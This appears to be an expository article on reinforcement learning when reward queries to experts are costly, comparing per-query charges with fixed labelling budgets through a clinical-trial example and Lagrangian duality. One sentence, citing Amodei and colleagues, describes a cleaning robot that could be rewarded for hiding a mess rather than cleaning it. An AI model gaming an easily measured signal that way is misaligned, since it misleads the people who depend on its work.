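# Charging for expert reward queries or capping them: per-query cost and fixed labelling budgets in reinforcement learning

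## Learning from rewards that an expert must supply

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from rewards, which are numbers that score the results of its actions. At each step the agent chooses an action, the environment (whatever the agent acts on) responds, and the action earns a reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, though some versions give later rewards less weight. The horizon, written T, is the number of rounds or steps in the run. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The agent tries to find a policy whose expected return is as high as possible, usually without knowing beforehand which actions earn high rewards.

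Standard accounts assume that the agent sees every reward. Observing rewards is free in a video game, where the score is on the screen, but it can be very expensive in a medical trial. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes a trial of two cheap treatments in which each additional patient costs £5,000, because doctors have to evaluate whether the treatment worked. After 200 patients, the hospital has spent £1 million on evaluations, and the difference between the two averages is tiny. The usual methods for running such a trial don't include the price of an evaluation, so they cannot be used to decide when the hospital should stop paying for more.

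### One choice repeated, or a chain of choices

The £5,000 trial is an example of a bandit, one of the simplest problems in the field. In each round, the agent picks one option, or arm, from a fixed set and receives a random reward. Each arm's rewards come from a distribution that stays the same throughout and that the agent does not know. The name comes from slot machines, but *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) traces the problem itself to Thompson's work on clinical trials in the 1930s. In the £5,000 trial, the arms are the two treatments, each patient is a round, and the reward is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise.

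An agent that always gives the treatment with the better record so far may settle on the worse one after some early bad luck. An agent that alternates for ever gives half its patients the worse one. Regret puts a number on both mistakes. Write M for the mean reward of the best arm and m(t) for the mean reward of the arm that the agent picks in round t. Then

regret = (M − m(1)) + (M − m(2)) + … + (M − m(T)).

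Suppose the first treatment cures 60% of patients, the second cures 50%, and the hospital has 1,000 patients to treat. Alternating between the treatments throughout gives 500 people the worse one, at a loss of 0.1 expected recoveries each, so the regret is 50. If the hospital alternates for only 200 patients and then uses one treatment for the rest, the regret is 10 if it picks the better one and 90 if it picks the worse one. These figures exclude doctors' fees, which Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues include in a separate total in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*.

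Actions often affect the choices available later, an effect that a bandit model leaves out. When a doctor treats the same patient for several months, for example, this month's drug changes the patient's condition and therefore what next month's drug can do. The standard model for such cases is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states. Each action earns a reward and moves the environment to a next state, drawn at random with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A bandit is the special case with only one state.

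Some rewards in a Markov decision process are not worth asking an expert about, because knowing them cannot change any decision. In Late Fork, a small example from Schulze and Evans, the agent passes through a row of states with one action available in each, then reaches a fork with two. It collects the rewards along the row whatever it does, so an agent that is charged for each query should ask only at the fork.

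### What the agent believes and what it never sees

The agent does not know the mean rewards. In the Bayesian approach, which Schulze and Evans take, it represents what it has learned about them as a belief, which is a probability distribution over the unknown quantities. It updates this belief by Bayes's rule after each observation. For example, if the agent starts out treating every cure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely and then observes s recoveries and f failures, its best estimate of the rate is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). Its uncertainty shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of patients.

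Suppose the doctors have evaluated 100 patients on each treatment and found 60 recoveries under the first and 58 under the second. The estimated recovery rates are 59.8% and 57.8%, each with a standard deviation of nearly five percentage points. Given these results, the probability that the first treatment is better is only about 61%. The observed difference is two points, but the true difference could still be ten points in either direction.

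Each evaluation is a query, a request to the expert for the reward of one action. If the agent doesn't make a query, the patient still recovers or fails to recover, and the agent isn't told which. That patient's reward counts toward the return, but the agent's belief doesn't change. Schulze and Evans give the agent a blank symbol in place of the missing reward, and the belief update skips blanks. If the agent recorded zeros instead, it would count every unqueried treatment as a failure.

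Querying the expert is of little use unless the return includes the rewards that the agent doesn't observe. With 1,000 patients and 200 evaluations, most of the benefit of knowing the better treatment goes to the 800 patients whom no doctor evaluates.

Charging for rewards also changes when an agent should experiment. In an ordinary bandit, an agent that tries a doubtful arm will probably lose some reward, but it always learns something. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) points out that when rewards must be queried, an agent should try an arm it believes to be inferior only if it also queries the result. Otherwise a patient, for example, gets the worse treatment and the agent learns nothing. The problem is slightly smaller in Markov decision processes, because the agent can observe how its actions change the state without a query.

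### Why the reward has to come from a person

For some tasks, a programmer can write the reward down in advance, as points in a game or a test that a piece of code must pass. Krueger and colleagues give driving in a busy city and holding a conversation as tasks where this is much harder. People judge them by ideas such as safety and enjoyment, which are difficult to turn into a formula for a machine that lacks those ideas. A person can instead score the agent's actions as they occur. The person then has to score only the actions the agent takes, rather than every conceivable action, but this is still slow. In a clinical trial, it may also require expensive medical tests.

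Content moderation has the same difficulty for a different reason. Tucker and colleagues contrast it with online advertising, where users' clicks give a fairly accurate signal at no extra cost. A system that moderates short-lived messages has to decide at once whether to let each one through, and it receives no such signal afterwards. Somebody has to read the message and compare it with the rules to determine whether the decision was right. That judgement comes too late for that message, so it is useful only for later decisions.

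Long professional work is perhaps the most demanding case. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on tasks from 44 occupations that take an expert seven hours on average. Other experts compared the models' work blind with a human professional's, and each comparison took over an hour. The design called for nine comparisons per task for every model, across 220 tasks. At an hour each, that is about 2,000 hours of expert time to evaluate one model, before any training. The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time, which helps to explain the appeal of cheaper substitutes. Expert time can also be expensive. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were advertising that rate to attorneys.

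### From a few labelled episodes to doctors' marking criteria

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an early general statement of the problem, using the example of an office-cleaning robot. The owner might really care about how satisfied a person would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but no one can do that after every training attempt. Signals that are easier to obtain, such as whether any dirt is visible, can reward the wrong behaviour, such as hiding the mess.

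Amodei and colleagues proposed a framework for this called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes (an episode is one complete attempt at the task), but its performance still depends on the reward from all of them. In one version, the agent sees rewards at random. In the version they found most interesting, it asks for the rewards that would teach it most, while trying to make few requests. The simplest method is to learn only from episodes where the reward is visible, which they expected to be very slow. They hoped that an agent could do nearly as well as if it had seen every reward, partly by learning which easily obtained signals predict the true reward and when to trust them. As a first experiment, they suggested simple control tasks with the reward visible on a random 10% of episodes.

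They called this problem scalable oversight. The term's meaning has since shifted, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) uses it for supervising models whose abilities or knowledge exceed the supervisor's. Experts can be scarce even when the model doesn't exceed them in either, as with the doctors in the £5,000 trial.

Recent work with language models bears out part of the 2016 hope. *TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on 4,000 mathematics questions with known answers and 12,000 without, and it did better than a model trained on 45,000 questions with answers. For a question without an answer, the method rewards whatever final answer most of the model's own attempts agree on. When the majority is wrong, training strengthens the mistake, so the method keeps only those questions on which the model's apparent progress over time resembles its progress on questions with known answers.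 This filter seems to account for much of the improvement, since a plain mixture of 1,000 questions with answers and 3,000 without gained only 0.6 points of accuracy over the 1,000 alone. However, the model did not choose which questions came with answers, and one answer to a mathematics question can be used to mark any number of attempts, whereas a doctor's verdict on a patient applies only to that patient.

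*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail a project that did rely on experts. The team collected 7,034 health questions, each with two candidate answers, and had three physicians independently pick the better answer to each. All three agreed on just 55.2% of the questions. A language model then drafted a list of marking criteria from the majority's choice, one physician proposed corrections, and a second checked them. Altogether, 111 physicians worked a total of 632.2 hours at $24 an hour, which is about five and a half minutes and a little over two dollars per question.

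During training, another language model rather than a doctor used the criteria to mark the model's attempts, so a few minutes of expert time could supply rewards for as many attempts as the training run needed. With the physician-corrected criteria, a small model's score on the hard part of HealthBench, a test of medical conversation, rose from 5.2% to 22.9%. With the uncorrected drafts it reached 21.2%, so the corrections added 1.7 points, some of which may be due to chance. They added 4.1 points on the full test, but on a separate test of medical safety and ethics the corrected criteria did worse than the drafts, 81.7% against 85.3%. These results don't measure what the doctors contributed overall, because the drafts already drew on the doctors' choices between answers, but they do show that a second round of expert time can improve the results much less than the first.

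### Two questions about the doctors' time

Return to the trial after its 200 evaluations, with 60 recoveries against 58 and 800 patients still to treat. Suppose the hospital can go on buying evaluations singly at £5,000. Its engineer will want to know: "what is one more evaluation worth?" There is a ceiling on the answer. If the hospital gave everyone the first treatment from now on, the expected regret under its present belief would be about 15 recoveries, and no amount of further evaluation could save more than that. (Whether 15 recoveries justify the fees depends on what a recovery is worth in pounds.)

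Below the ceiling, the 201st evaluation is worth nothing on its own, because neither result would change which treatment looks better. Any value it has comes from the evaluations that might follow it, since the first treatment would have to fail four times in a row for its estimate to fall below the second's. Krueger and colleagues make the general point that one observation seldom changes which arm the agent estimates to be best, and that an agent that looks only one observation ahead stops querying too soon.

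Another hospital might start its trial having already contracted doctors for 200 evaluations, with no refund for unused ones, so the fee no longer affects any decision. Its engineer instead has to decide how best to use the evaluations, which means choosing which patients the doctors should see, on which treatment and how early. Timing matters because an evaluation of the last patient comes too late to help anyone in the trial.

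## Two models of scarce expert time: a charge per query and a limit on queries

The hospital that buys evaluations one at a time for £5,000 each needs a different mathematical model from the hospital that has already contracted for 200, even if their patients, treatments and doctors are the same. In the first model, each query lowers the total that the agent is trying to maximise. In the second, queries don't change that total, but a separate rule limits how many the agent can make.

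### A charge for each query

Krueger and colleagues first presented the charged model at a workshop in 2016, under the name active reinforcement learning. Schulze and Evans define it as a tuple (S, A, P, R, τ, c). The first five items are the states, actions, transition probabilities, reward distributions and horizon of an ordinary Markov decision process, with the horizon written τ instead of T. The sixth is the query cost c, a positive number in the same units as the rewards. At the start, the agent knows all of these except P and R.

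In each step the agent chooses an action and also chooses whether to query it. Write r(t) for the reward in step t, and let i(t) be 1 if the agent queries and 0 if it doesn't. Then

return = [r(1) − c × i(1)] + [r(2) − c × i(2)] + … + [r(T) − c × i(T)].

As before, rewards that the agent doesn't see still count. A bandit with K arms becomes a problem with 2K actions, since the agent can pull each arm with or without a query. Querying lowers the current round's payoff by exactly c, and any benefit comes in later rounds. Some standard algorithms fail for this reason. Schulze and Evans note that a program that only keeps a running estimate of each action's value will learn to avoid querying altogether, even when some actions need many queries.

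To compare strategies under a charge, Tucker and colleagues add the fees to the regret:

cost-inclusive regret = regret + c × number of queries.

Take the earlier trial with 1,000 patients and cure rates of 60% and 50%. Suppose the hospital alternates the treatments for 200 patients, pays doctors to evaluate all of them, and gives the other 800 whichever treatment did better. It will pick the better treatment about 92% of the time, so its expected regret is about 16 recoveries. If the hospital values a recovery at £50,000, a £5,000 evaluation has a cost c of 0.1 recoveries. The 200 evaluations add 20, so the cost-inclusive regret is about 36. Choosing one treatment for everybody by coin toss requires no evaluations and has an expected regret of 50, so paying for the evaluations is better. But if the hospital values a recovery at £20,000, c is 0.25, the cost-inclusive regret is about 66, and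 the coin toss is better.

Papers on charges often use "regret" to mean the total including query charges. Krueger and colleagues do so, as do Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini (2025) in *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations*. Papers on limits normally leave queries out of regret, so a reader can't compare regret figures across the two literatures without checking the definition.

The papers also differ in which rewards the agent can query. Baudry and colleagues let it query the rewards of arms it didn't play, at a cost of c each. This is impossible in a clinical trial, because a patient who took one drug cannot show how they would have responded to another. Krueger and colleagues let the agent query only the reward for its current action, and they assume that the answer arrives immediately. They acknowledge that keeping a person on call is expensive, and suggest a query cost that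 varies with the situation.

### A limit on the number of queries

Efroni, Merlis and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning*, give a general definition of the query-limit model that covers several kinds of limit. The agent maximises the expected value of r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T), with nothing deducted for queries, and may query only while it has allowance left. With a single labelling budget B for the whole run, the condition is i(1) + i(2) + … + i(T) ≤ B. After its last query, the agent continues to act on what it has learned.

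| Kind of limit | Condition | Example in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Hard budget | Queries in every single run ≤ B | Never more than 200 evaluations, whatever the results |
| Expected budget | Average number of queries over runs ≤ B | 200 evaluations on average over many similar trials |
| Budget released over time | Queries up to round t ≤ B(t), where B(t) never falls | One more evaluation with every fifth patient |
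| Replenished budget | As above, with B(t) = B₀ × (1 + t/N, the fraction rounded down) | 20 evaluations at the start and 20 more at every hundredth patient |
| Weighted budget | Sum of w(a) over all queried actions a ≤ B | 40 hours of doctors' time, at 10 minutes for one treatment and 30 for the other |

An expected budget limits only the average number of queries, so a single run can exceed it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) meets such a budget by querying at each step with probability k/T, where k is the target average and T is the number of steps. With k = 200 and T = 1,000, the hospital evaluates each patient with a probability of one in five, and about one run in twenty uses more than 220 evaluations. A plan that makes 400 queries in half of all runs and none in the other half also meets the budget. A hospital that can never pay for more than 200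 evaluations needs a hard budget.

When a budget arrives over time, B(t) is the total released so far, and the agent can carry unused queries forward. The timing can matter as much as the amount. If 200 evaluations become available only for the last 200 of 1,000 patients, the agent has to guess for the first 800. Efroni and colleagues mention allowances that expire as a possible extension. For example, a doctor who can spare two hours every Friday may not be able to add this week's unused time to next Friday's session.

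In a weighted budget, w(a) is in units of the budget, such as minutes, and never enters the return. Efroni and colleagues write it as c(a), which is easily confused with a query cost. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted budget for an agent that sends each prompt to one of several language models. Evaluating an answer uses a different amount of the budget for each model, and the agent evaluates a model only after using it a number of times proportional to that amount. It therefore evaluates models with larger weights less often, and each model's share of the budget used matches its share of the prompts.

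Under a limit, the agent must also decide when to ask. For a plain bandit with a single allowance at the start, Efroni and colleagues prove that the agent loses nothing by making all B queries in the first B rounds. The patients are interchangeable, so the hospital can move the ones it wants to evaluate to the front of the queue. This no longer holds when patients differ. If new permissions arrive one at a time, and only on days when the clinic sees children, a hospital that uses each permission immediately never evaluates an adult. Efroni and colleagues use a case like this to show that asking whenever possible can fail badly. Drifting cure rates are another reason to wait. *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Li, 2025) studies a hard budget under such drift. Its method spreads queries through the run, because an agent that used them all early would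 not notice a treatment losing its effect.

Some work mixes the vocabulary of charges and limits. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes its robot-learning problem as constrained, yet represents the person's limited time and attention by a cost c for each query. This cost is a charge if it lowers the agent's objective, and a limit if it only restricts what the agent may do.

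### Three problems that look similar

Active learning, the older field from which active reinforcement learning takes its name, also tries to use few labels. A program learning to classify images, for example, might pick 1,000 from a large collection for a person to label. Usually only the accuracy of the finished classifier matters, so wrong guesses during training don't count against it. In the trial, however, a patient who gets the worse treatment while the hospital is still learning counts as much as any other patient.

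A more closely related problem starts from a record of past actions whose rewards nobody has scored. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) choose B states from such a record, obtain the rewards there, and train a policy on the partly labelled data. They can pick any state in the record, whereas a live agent can query only what it reaches. In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) show that the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most the sum of two terms, one that depends on which actions the record contains and one that depends on the remaining uncertainty about rewards. More labels reduce the uncertainty but can't add missing actions to the record. A live agent decides which actions to take as well as which to query, so it has to plan both together.

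Another literature limits actions instead of queries. In *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013), a retailer has B items to sell to T customers and chooses a price for each customer. A sale at price p earns p and uses up one item. The retailer always sees the result, and the process ends when the stock runs out. A hospital with only 200 doses of a drug has this kind of problem, but one with only 200 evaluations can continue treating patients after the last evaluation. The best behaviour also differs, because if two equally good drugs each have a stock of 200 doses, using both doubles the number of patients the hospital can treat, whereas a limit on evaluations gives no such reason to use both.

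An agent can also be charged for observing its state. *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor deciding which tests to order for a suspicious skin blemish. Its formula is almost the same as the one for active reinforcement learning, with rewards minus a cost for each measurement, but the agent always sees its reward. If the agent doesn't measure its state, it has to choose its next action from an estimate, so the missing information can immediately lead to a worse choice. An agent that skips a reward query still knows its state and lacks only a judgement of its last action. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) describes a technique used for both problems, which splits each action into a version with an observation and a version without, and subtracts the cost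 from the reward.

### What each model leaves out

A charge per query does not fix the total bill. The number of evaluations needed to tell two treatments apart grows with the inverse square of the difference between them, so a gap of five percentage points needs about four times as many as a gap of ten. At the same £5,000 fee, one trial might cost £1 million and another £4 million, unless the agent decides that the smaller difference isn't worth paying to detect. The hospital can't predict the bill because it doesn't know the gap beforehand, so if it has only £1 million, it needs a limit as well as a charge.

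A charge also requires someone to express the expert's time in units of reward. Baudry and colleagues describe this as putting learning and information on the same scale, and treat a budget as an external constraint. Efroni and colleagues object that the conversion is often infeasible. Their example is a recommendation system that annoys its users by asking for feedback, where there is no clear way to quantify the annoyance. Similarly, Wei and colleagues chose a limit because the right trade-off between rewards and feedback was not clear in advance. The objection is reasonable, but whoever sets the limit still has to decide how much feedback is enough.

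Both models assume that the expert is available while the money or the allowance lasts. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*. In their model, a supervisor may be absent, and the agent may have to press a button or move to an area with sensors before it can see a reward. Some rewards stay hidden whatever the agent does, and the agent plans as if these had the lowest possible value.

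A limit on queries gives no reason to leave any of them unused. Suppose that after 120 of the 200 evaluations, one treatment is so far ahead that the remaining 80 could not change the hospital's choice. A plan that uses all 80 anyway has the same expected return as one that stops at 120. Stopping would benefit the doctors' other patients, but the objective doesn't include that benefit.

The value curve W(B) gives the highest expected task reward that the agent can obtain with a budget of B queries. Its slope, the extra reward from one more permitted query, is the shadow price. If the best plan under a budget of 200 never uses more than 199, then W(200) = W(199), and the shadow price of the 200th query is zero.

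Wei and colleagues' experiments give a rough picture of such a curve. They simulated 60,000 prompts and six language models, and the agent could see an evaluation only of the model that had answered. Raising the budget from 1,000 evaluations to 2,000 reduced regret from 3,583 to 3,084, or about 0.5 per extra evaluation. Raising it from 10,000 to 20,000 reduced regret from 1,839 to 1,568, or less than 0.03 per extra evaluation. These figures only approximate the curve, because they come from one algorithm and W assumes the best possible one. At a query cost of 0.1, the charges for those last 10,000 evaluations would total 1,000 units of reward and the evaluations would reduce regret by 271, but an agent with a budget of 20,000 and no charge per query would use them all.

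A shadow price of zero doesn't always mean that a larger increase in the limit would be useless. In the trial with 60 recoveries against 58, the shadow price of the 201st evaluation is zero, but allowing four more evaluations would have some value.

### Free queries and unaffordable ones

At the extremes the two models lead to the same behaviour. Schulze and Evans require c to be positive, but if it is zero, the agent can query in every round at no loss, cost-inclusive regret equals regret, and the problem is an ordinary bandit. A budget of B = T has the same effect, since the agent can never run out. (For tasks that consist of many episodes, Efroni and colleagues count queries by step, so the ordinary case needs a budget equal to the number of episodes times the steps in each.)

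If c is very large, the agent never asks and relies on its initial beliefs, just as it must when B = 0. After 200 evaluations in the trial, further information could save at most about 15 recoveries, so no further query can be worthwhile if c is above 15. At £5,000 an evaluation, c would be that high only if a hospital valued a recovery at less than about £330. Most hospitals would value one far more highly, so their charge lies between the extremes, where a Lagrangian links it to an expected budget.

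## The Lagrangian relation between a charge and an expected budget

The method of Lagrange multipliers, a standard way to replace a limit with a penalty, shows which charge per query corresponds to which expected budget.

### From a limit to a charge and back

Write V for a policy's expected task reward, with nothing deducted for queries, and N for the expected number of queries it makes. With an expected budget of B, the agent has to

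maximise V, subject to N ≤ B.

To form the Lagrangian, drop the limit and instead subtract λ units of reward for every query above B. The number λ, called the multiplier, is zero or positive. A policy that makes fewer than B queries earns a credit at the same rate, so

Lagrangian = V − λ(N − B) = (V − λN) + λB.

The bracket is the expected return of an agent that is charged λ per query. The last term, λB, is the same for every policy, so it can't change which one is best. For a fixed λ, maximising the Lagrangian therefore has the same solution as the charged problem with c = λ. If c is 0.1 recoveries and B is 200, λB is 20 recoveries. It is as if the hospital gave the agent 200 evaluations at the start, then sold it more or bought back unused ones at 0.1 recoveries each.

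The argument also works in the other direction. Suppose that a policy is optimal at charge c, earns V* and makes N* queries on average. Every other policy has V − cN ≤ V* − cN*, which rearranges to

V ≤ V* − c(N* − N).

A policy that makes at most N* queries therefore can't earn more than V*, so the charged agent's policy is also the best one under an expected budget of N*. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (Everett, 1963) proved this for any objective over any set of options. Everett called the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is correct, though it may not find one for every limit.

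Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, proved a version of this relation for Markov decision processes with long-run averages. They also showed that raising the charge never leads to more queries. If a policy that is optimal at a high charge made more queries than one that is optimal at a low charge, lowering the charge would benefit it more. Since it was already at least as good at the high charge, it would be strictly better at the low charge, and the other policy could not have been optimal there.

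Every charge thus has a matching budget. Whether every budget has a matching charge depends on the shape of the value curve.

### Coin tosses and the shape of the value curve

Under an expected budget, W(B) is the highest V among policies with N ≤ B. W never falls as B grows, because any policy that fits a smaller budget also fits a larger one. If the agent can choose between policies at random, W is concave, so its slope never increases.

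To see this, take the best policy for a budget of B₁ and the best one for B₂. Before the run begins, the agent picks the B₁ policy with probability μ and the B₂ policy otherwise. Its average number of queries is at most μB₁ + (1 − μ)B₂, and its expected reward is the same weighted average of W(B₁) and W(B₂). The best policy for that intermediate budget must do at least as well, so

W(μB₁ + (1 − μ)B₂) ≥ μW(B₁) + (1 − μ)W(B₂).

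On a graph, no point of the curve lies below the straight line between two others.

In the trial with 60 recoveries against 58, a hard budget of one further evaluation gains nothing, but a budget of one on average does gain something if the hospital can toss a coin. The hospital could evaluate patients on the first treatment until one recovers or four in a row fail to, and change treatments only after four failures. Under its present belief, this plan takes about 1.6 evaluations on average and gains about 0.07 recoveries. If a weighted coin toss makes the hospital follow the plan with a probability of 61% and otherwise make no evaluations, the average falls to one and the gain to about 0.04 recoveries. This gain is tiny, but it means the curve now rises from the start.

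Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, argued that where random choices are acceptable, the problem should include them from the outset. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* mentions accountability and explainability as obstacles to using them, and a hospital might find it hard to explain why it flipped a coin to decide how much evidence to collect. Without random choices, the curve can have dents, and some budgets then match no charge.

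### The right charge is the slope

A charged agent in effect chooses its own budget. If it makes B queries on average, the most it can earn before charges is W(B), so it picks the B that maximises W(B) − cB. Another query adds more reward than it costs only while the slope of W is greater than c, so the agent stops where the slope equals c. To make it stop at a given B, the hospital should set c to the slope of W at that B, which is called the shadow price.

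The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* prove for smooth problems that the multiplier, or shadow price, equals the derivative of the best attainable value with respect to the limit. In their example, a firm makes goods from a limited stock of raw material, and the shadow price is the most the firm would pay for one more unit of material, since that is the extra profit the unit would bring. If the value curve has a corner at B, any charge between the slopes on either side is a valid multiplier.

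Suppose W(B) = 20√B. The slope is 10/√B, so a budget of 25 corresponds to a charge of 2 and a budget of 100 to a charge of 1.

| Budget B | Task reward 20√B | Matching charge c = 10/√B | Total charges cB | Reward after charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 200 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.5 | 200 | 200 |

We can check this in reverse by removing the budget and charging the agent 2 per query. The agent then maximises 20√B − 2B, whose derivative, 10/√B − 2, is zero at B = 25. It makes 25 queries and keeps 50 units of reward after charges, whereas with 16 or 36 queries it would keep 48. In general, a charge of c per query leads to 100/c² queries, so halving the charge per query quadruples the number of queries and doubles the total charge.

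The slope at 25 queries differs slightly from the value of a whole extra query, but the curve is smooth enough that the difference hardly matters. The 25th query adds about 2.02 units of reward, and the 26th adds about 1.98.

### When the allowance goes unused

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients and an expected budget of 1,000 evaluations. An evaluation of the last patient can't help anyone else in the trial, so the hospital loses nothing by stopping at 999. Raising the budget to 1,001 would also add nothing. The slope of the value curve at 1,000 is therefore zero, which makes the matching charge zero.

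This is an instance of complementary slackness, the rule that

c × (B − N) = 0.

Either the charge is zero or the policy uses the whole budget, or both. Brooks and Geoffrion used this condition to extend Everett's result to limits that don't affect the optimum. A policy solves the limited problem if it is optimal at charge c and averages no more than B queries, and exactly B if c is positive. The budget still has to be checked when c is zero, because a policy can then make useless queries and remain optimal at that charge. For example, it can evaluate all 1,000 patients when the budget is 999.

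### An upper bound for every charge

For every charge, the highest Lagrangian over all policies is also an upper bound on W(B). The best policy under the budget makes at most B queries, so its Lagrangian is W(B) plus a credit for any unused queries, and the highest Lagrangian is at least as large.

With W(B) = 20√B, an agent charged c per query has a maximum net return of 100/c. Adding 25c, the total charge for a budget of 25 queries, gives an upper bound on W(25) of 100/c + 25c. This bound is 125 at a charge of either 1 or 4. Its minimum, at a charge of 2, is 100, which equals W(25).

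The dual problem is to find the charge with the lowest bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and W(B). In this example the gap is zero. If it were positive, no charge could make it optimal for the agent to use the whole budget. If a charge did, the agent's policy would also be the best one under the budget, and with no unused queries to credit, the bound at that charge would equal W(B). Describing querying in a standard form helps show when the gap is zero in general.

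### Treating the agent's belief as its state

A constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with a limit on the expected total of a second quantity, in addition to reward. Here, that quantity is 1 for each query and 0 otherwise. The environment's states alone are not enough to describe the agent's problem. A bandit, for example, has only one state, but a sensible agent behaves differently after 200 evaluations than after none.

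The remedy is to include the agent's belief and the number of steps left in the state. In the trial of two treatments, the belief depends on only four counts, the recorded recoveries and failures for each treatment. Suppose the first treatment has 60 recoveries and 40 failures. If the hospital gives that treatment and queries the result, the recovery count rises to 61 with a probability of 59.8%, and otherwise the failure count rises to 41. If the hospital doesn't query, the counts stay the same. The expected reward is 0.598 whether or not it queries. The next state depends only on the current state and action, as a Markov decision process requires.

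The belief-state model is exact, but a run of 1,000 patients has about 42 billion possible sets of four counts. Krueger and colleagues describe computing the long-term value of reward information as intractable even in bandits. The model is more useful for proving how charges and budgets are related than for calculating what a real agent should do.

### Why the problem is linear

Optimising directly over a policy's probabilities is awkward even when there are few states, because the probabilities multiply along a run. Suppose the agent queries the first patient with probability p and, only if it did, queries the second with probability q. The expected number of queries is then p + pq, which contains the product pq.

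The product disappears if the unknowns are unconditional probabilities. Let x be the probability that the agent queries the first patient and y the probability that it queries the second. The expected number of queries is x + y, and the only constraint linking x and y is that y can't exceed x. The agent can recover its original rule from q = y/x.

An occupancy measure does this for the whole problem. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) defines it, for runs of fixed length, as the probability that the agent is in a given state and takes a given action at each step. V is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by the reward of the action. N is the sum of the probabilities of all actions that include a query. Both are linear, meaning they are weighted sums of the unknown probabilities.

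The probability of arriving in a state must also equal the total probability of the actions the agent takes there. These conditions are linear too, so the whole problem is a linear program, which maximises one weighted sum subject to limits on others. Dividing the probability of each action in a state by the probability of being in that state turns a solution back into a policy. Averaging two occupancy measures always gives another valid one, so the agent can reproduce the effect of a single coin toss between two policies at the start by randomising its actions at each step instead.

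Every linear program has a dual, with one variable for each constraint of the original. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) writes out both programs. For a query budget, the dual has a value for each state and a single multiplier c, and it minimises the starting state's value plus cB. Each state's value must be at least what any action there would earn after the query charge, including the value of the states that follow. This is the charged problem again, with the same constant cB. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies c with the shadow price that economists use to allocate scarce resources.

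### The zero-duality-gap theorem

A finite linear program and its dual have equal optimal values whenever some policy meets the limit. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that this equality also holds when states and actions can be continuous. They averaged occupancy measures to show that the value curve is concave, then applied a classical result that the two optimal values are equal when a curve of this kind is concave.

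The theorem's conditions include that all rewards are bounded, as are the quantities under a limit. A query count meets this condition because it is never more than 1 per step. Slater's condition must also hold, which means that some policy stays strictly below the limit. Never querying does so if the query budget is positive, but the condition fails at a budget of zero because no policy can make fewer than zero queries. On the curve 20√B, for example, the slope at zero is infinite and a charge of c leads to 100/c² queries, so no finite charge brings the number down to zero.

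Paternain and colleagues also assume an infinite run in which later rewards and queries count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a query after 100 steps uses only about 37% as much of the budget as one at the start. Most hospitals don't have this kind of budget, because a doctor's hundredth hour normally costs as much as the first. The version for runs of fixed length in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* fits an undiscounted count of queries better. For a system that runs indefinitely, *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) proves a corresponding result for long-run averages, where the limit would be a rate, such as one evaluation for every five patients.

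*Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) points out that the averaging argument fails if the agent may use only deterministic policies. The paper still proves a zero gap for these policies when no single random outcome in the environment has positive probability. That proof doesn't cover the trial, where each evaluation has only two possible results.

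The agent's uncertainty about rewards need not be a serious obstacle, because planning over beliefs turns a finite trial into an ordinary constrained problem, as above. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) proves a zero duality gap under Slater's condition for agents that only partly observe their state, using policies that may randomise after every possible history of observations. However, the hospital must accept a guarantee that holds on average over its belief. If it wants a guarantee against the worst of several possible environments, a gap may appear, according to *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025).

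An agent usually represents its policy with a neural network, which can't express every policy. Paternain and colleagues showed that the resulting error is at most proportional to how badly the network approximates the policies it would need. They tested this on a grid where the shortest path to a goal crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When they solved the charged problem exactly at each stage, the error practically vanished. It grew as they made the representation coarser, and with a very coarse one the agent failed to learn a successful policy.

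### Equal values, different policies

If the gap is zero, the best value of the Lagrangian at the right charge equals W(B), but a policy that achieves that value may still exceed the budget.

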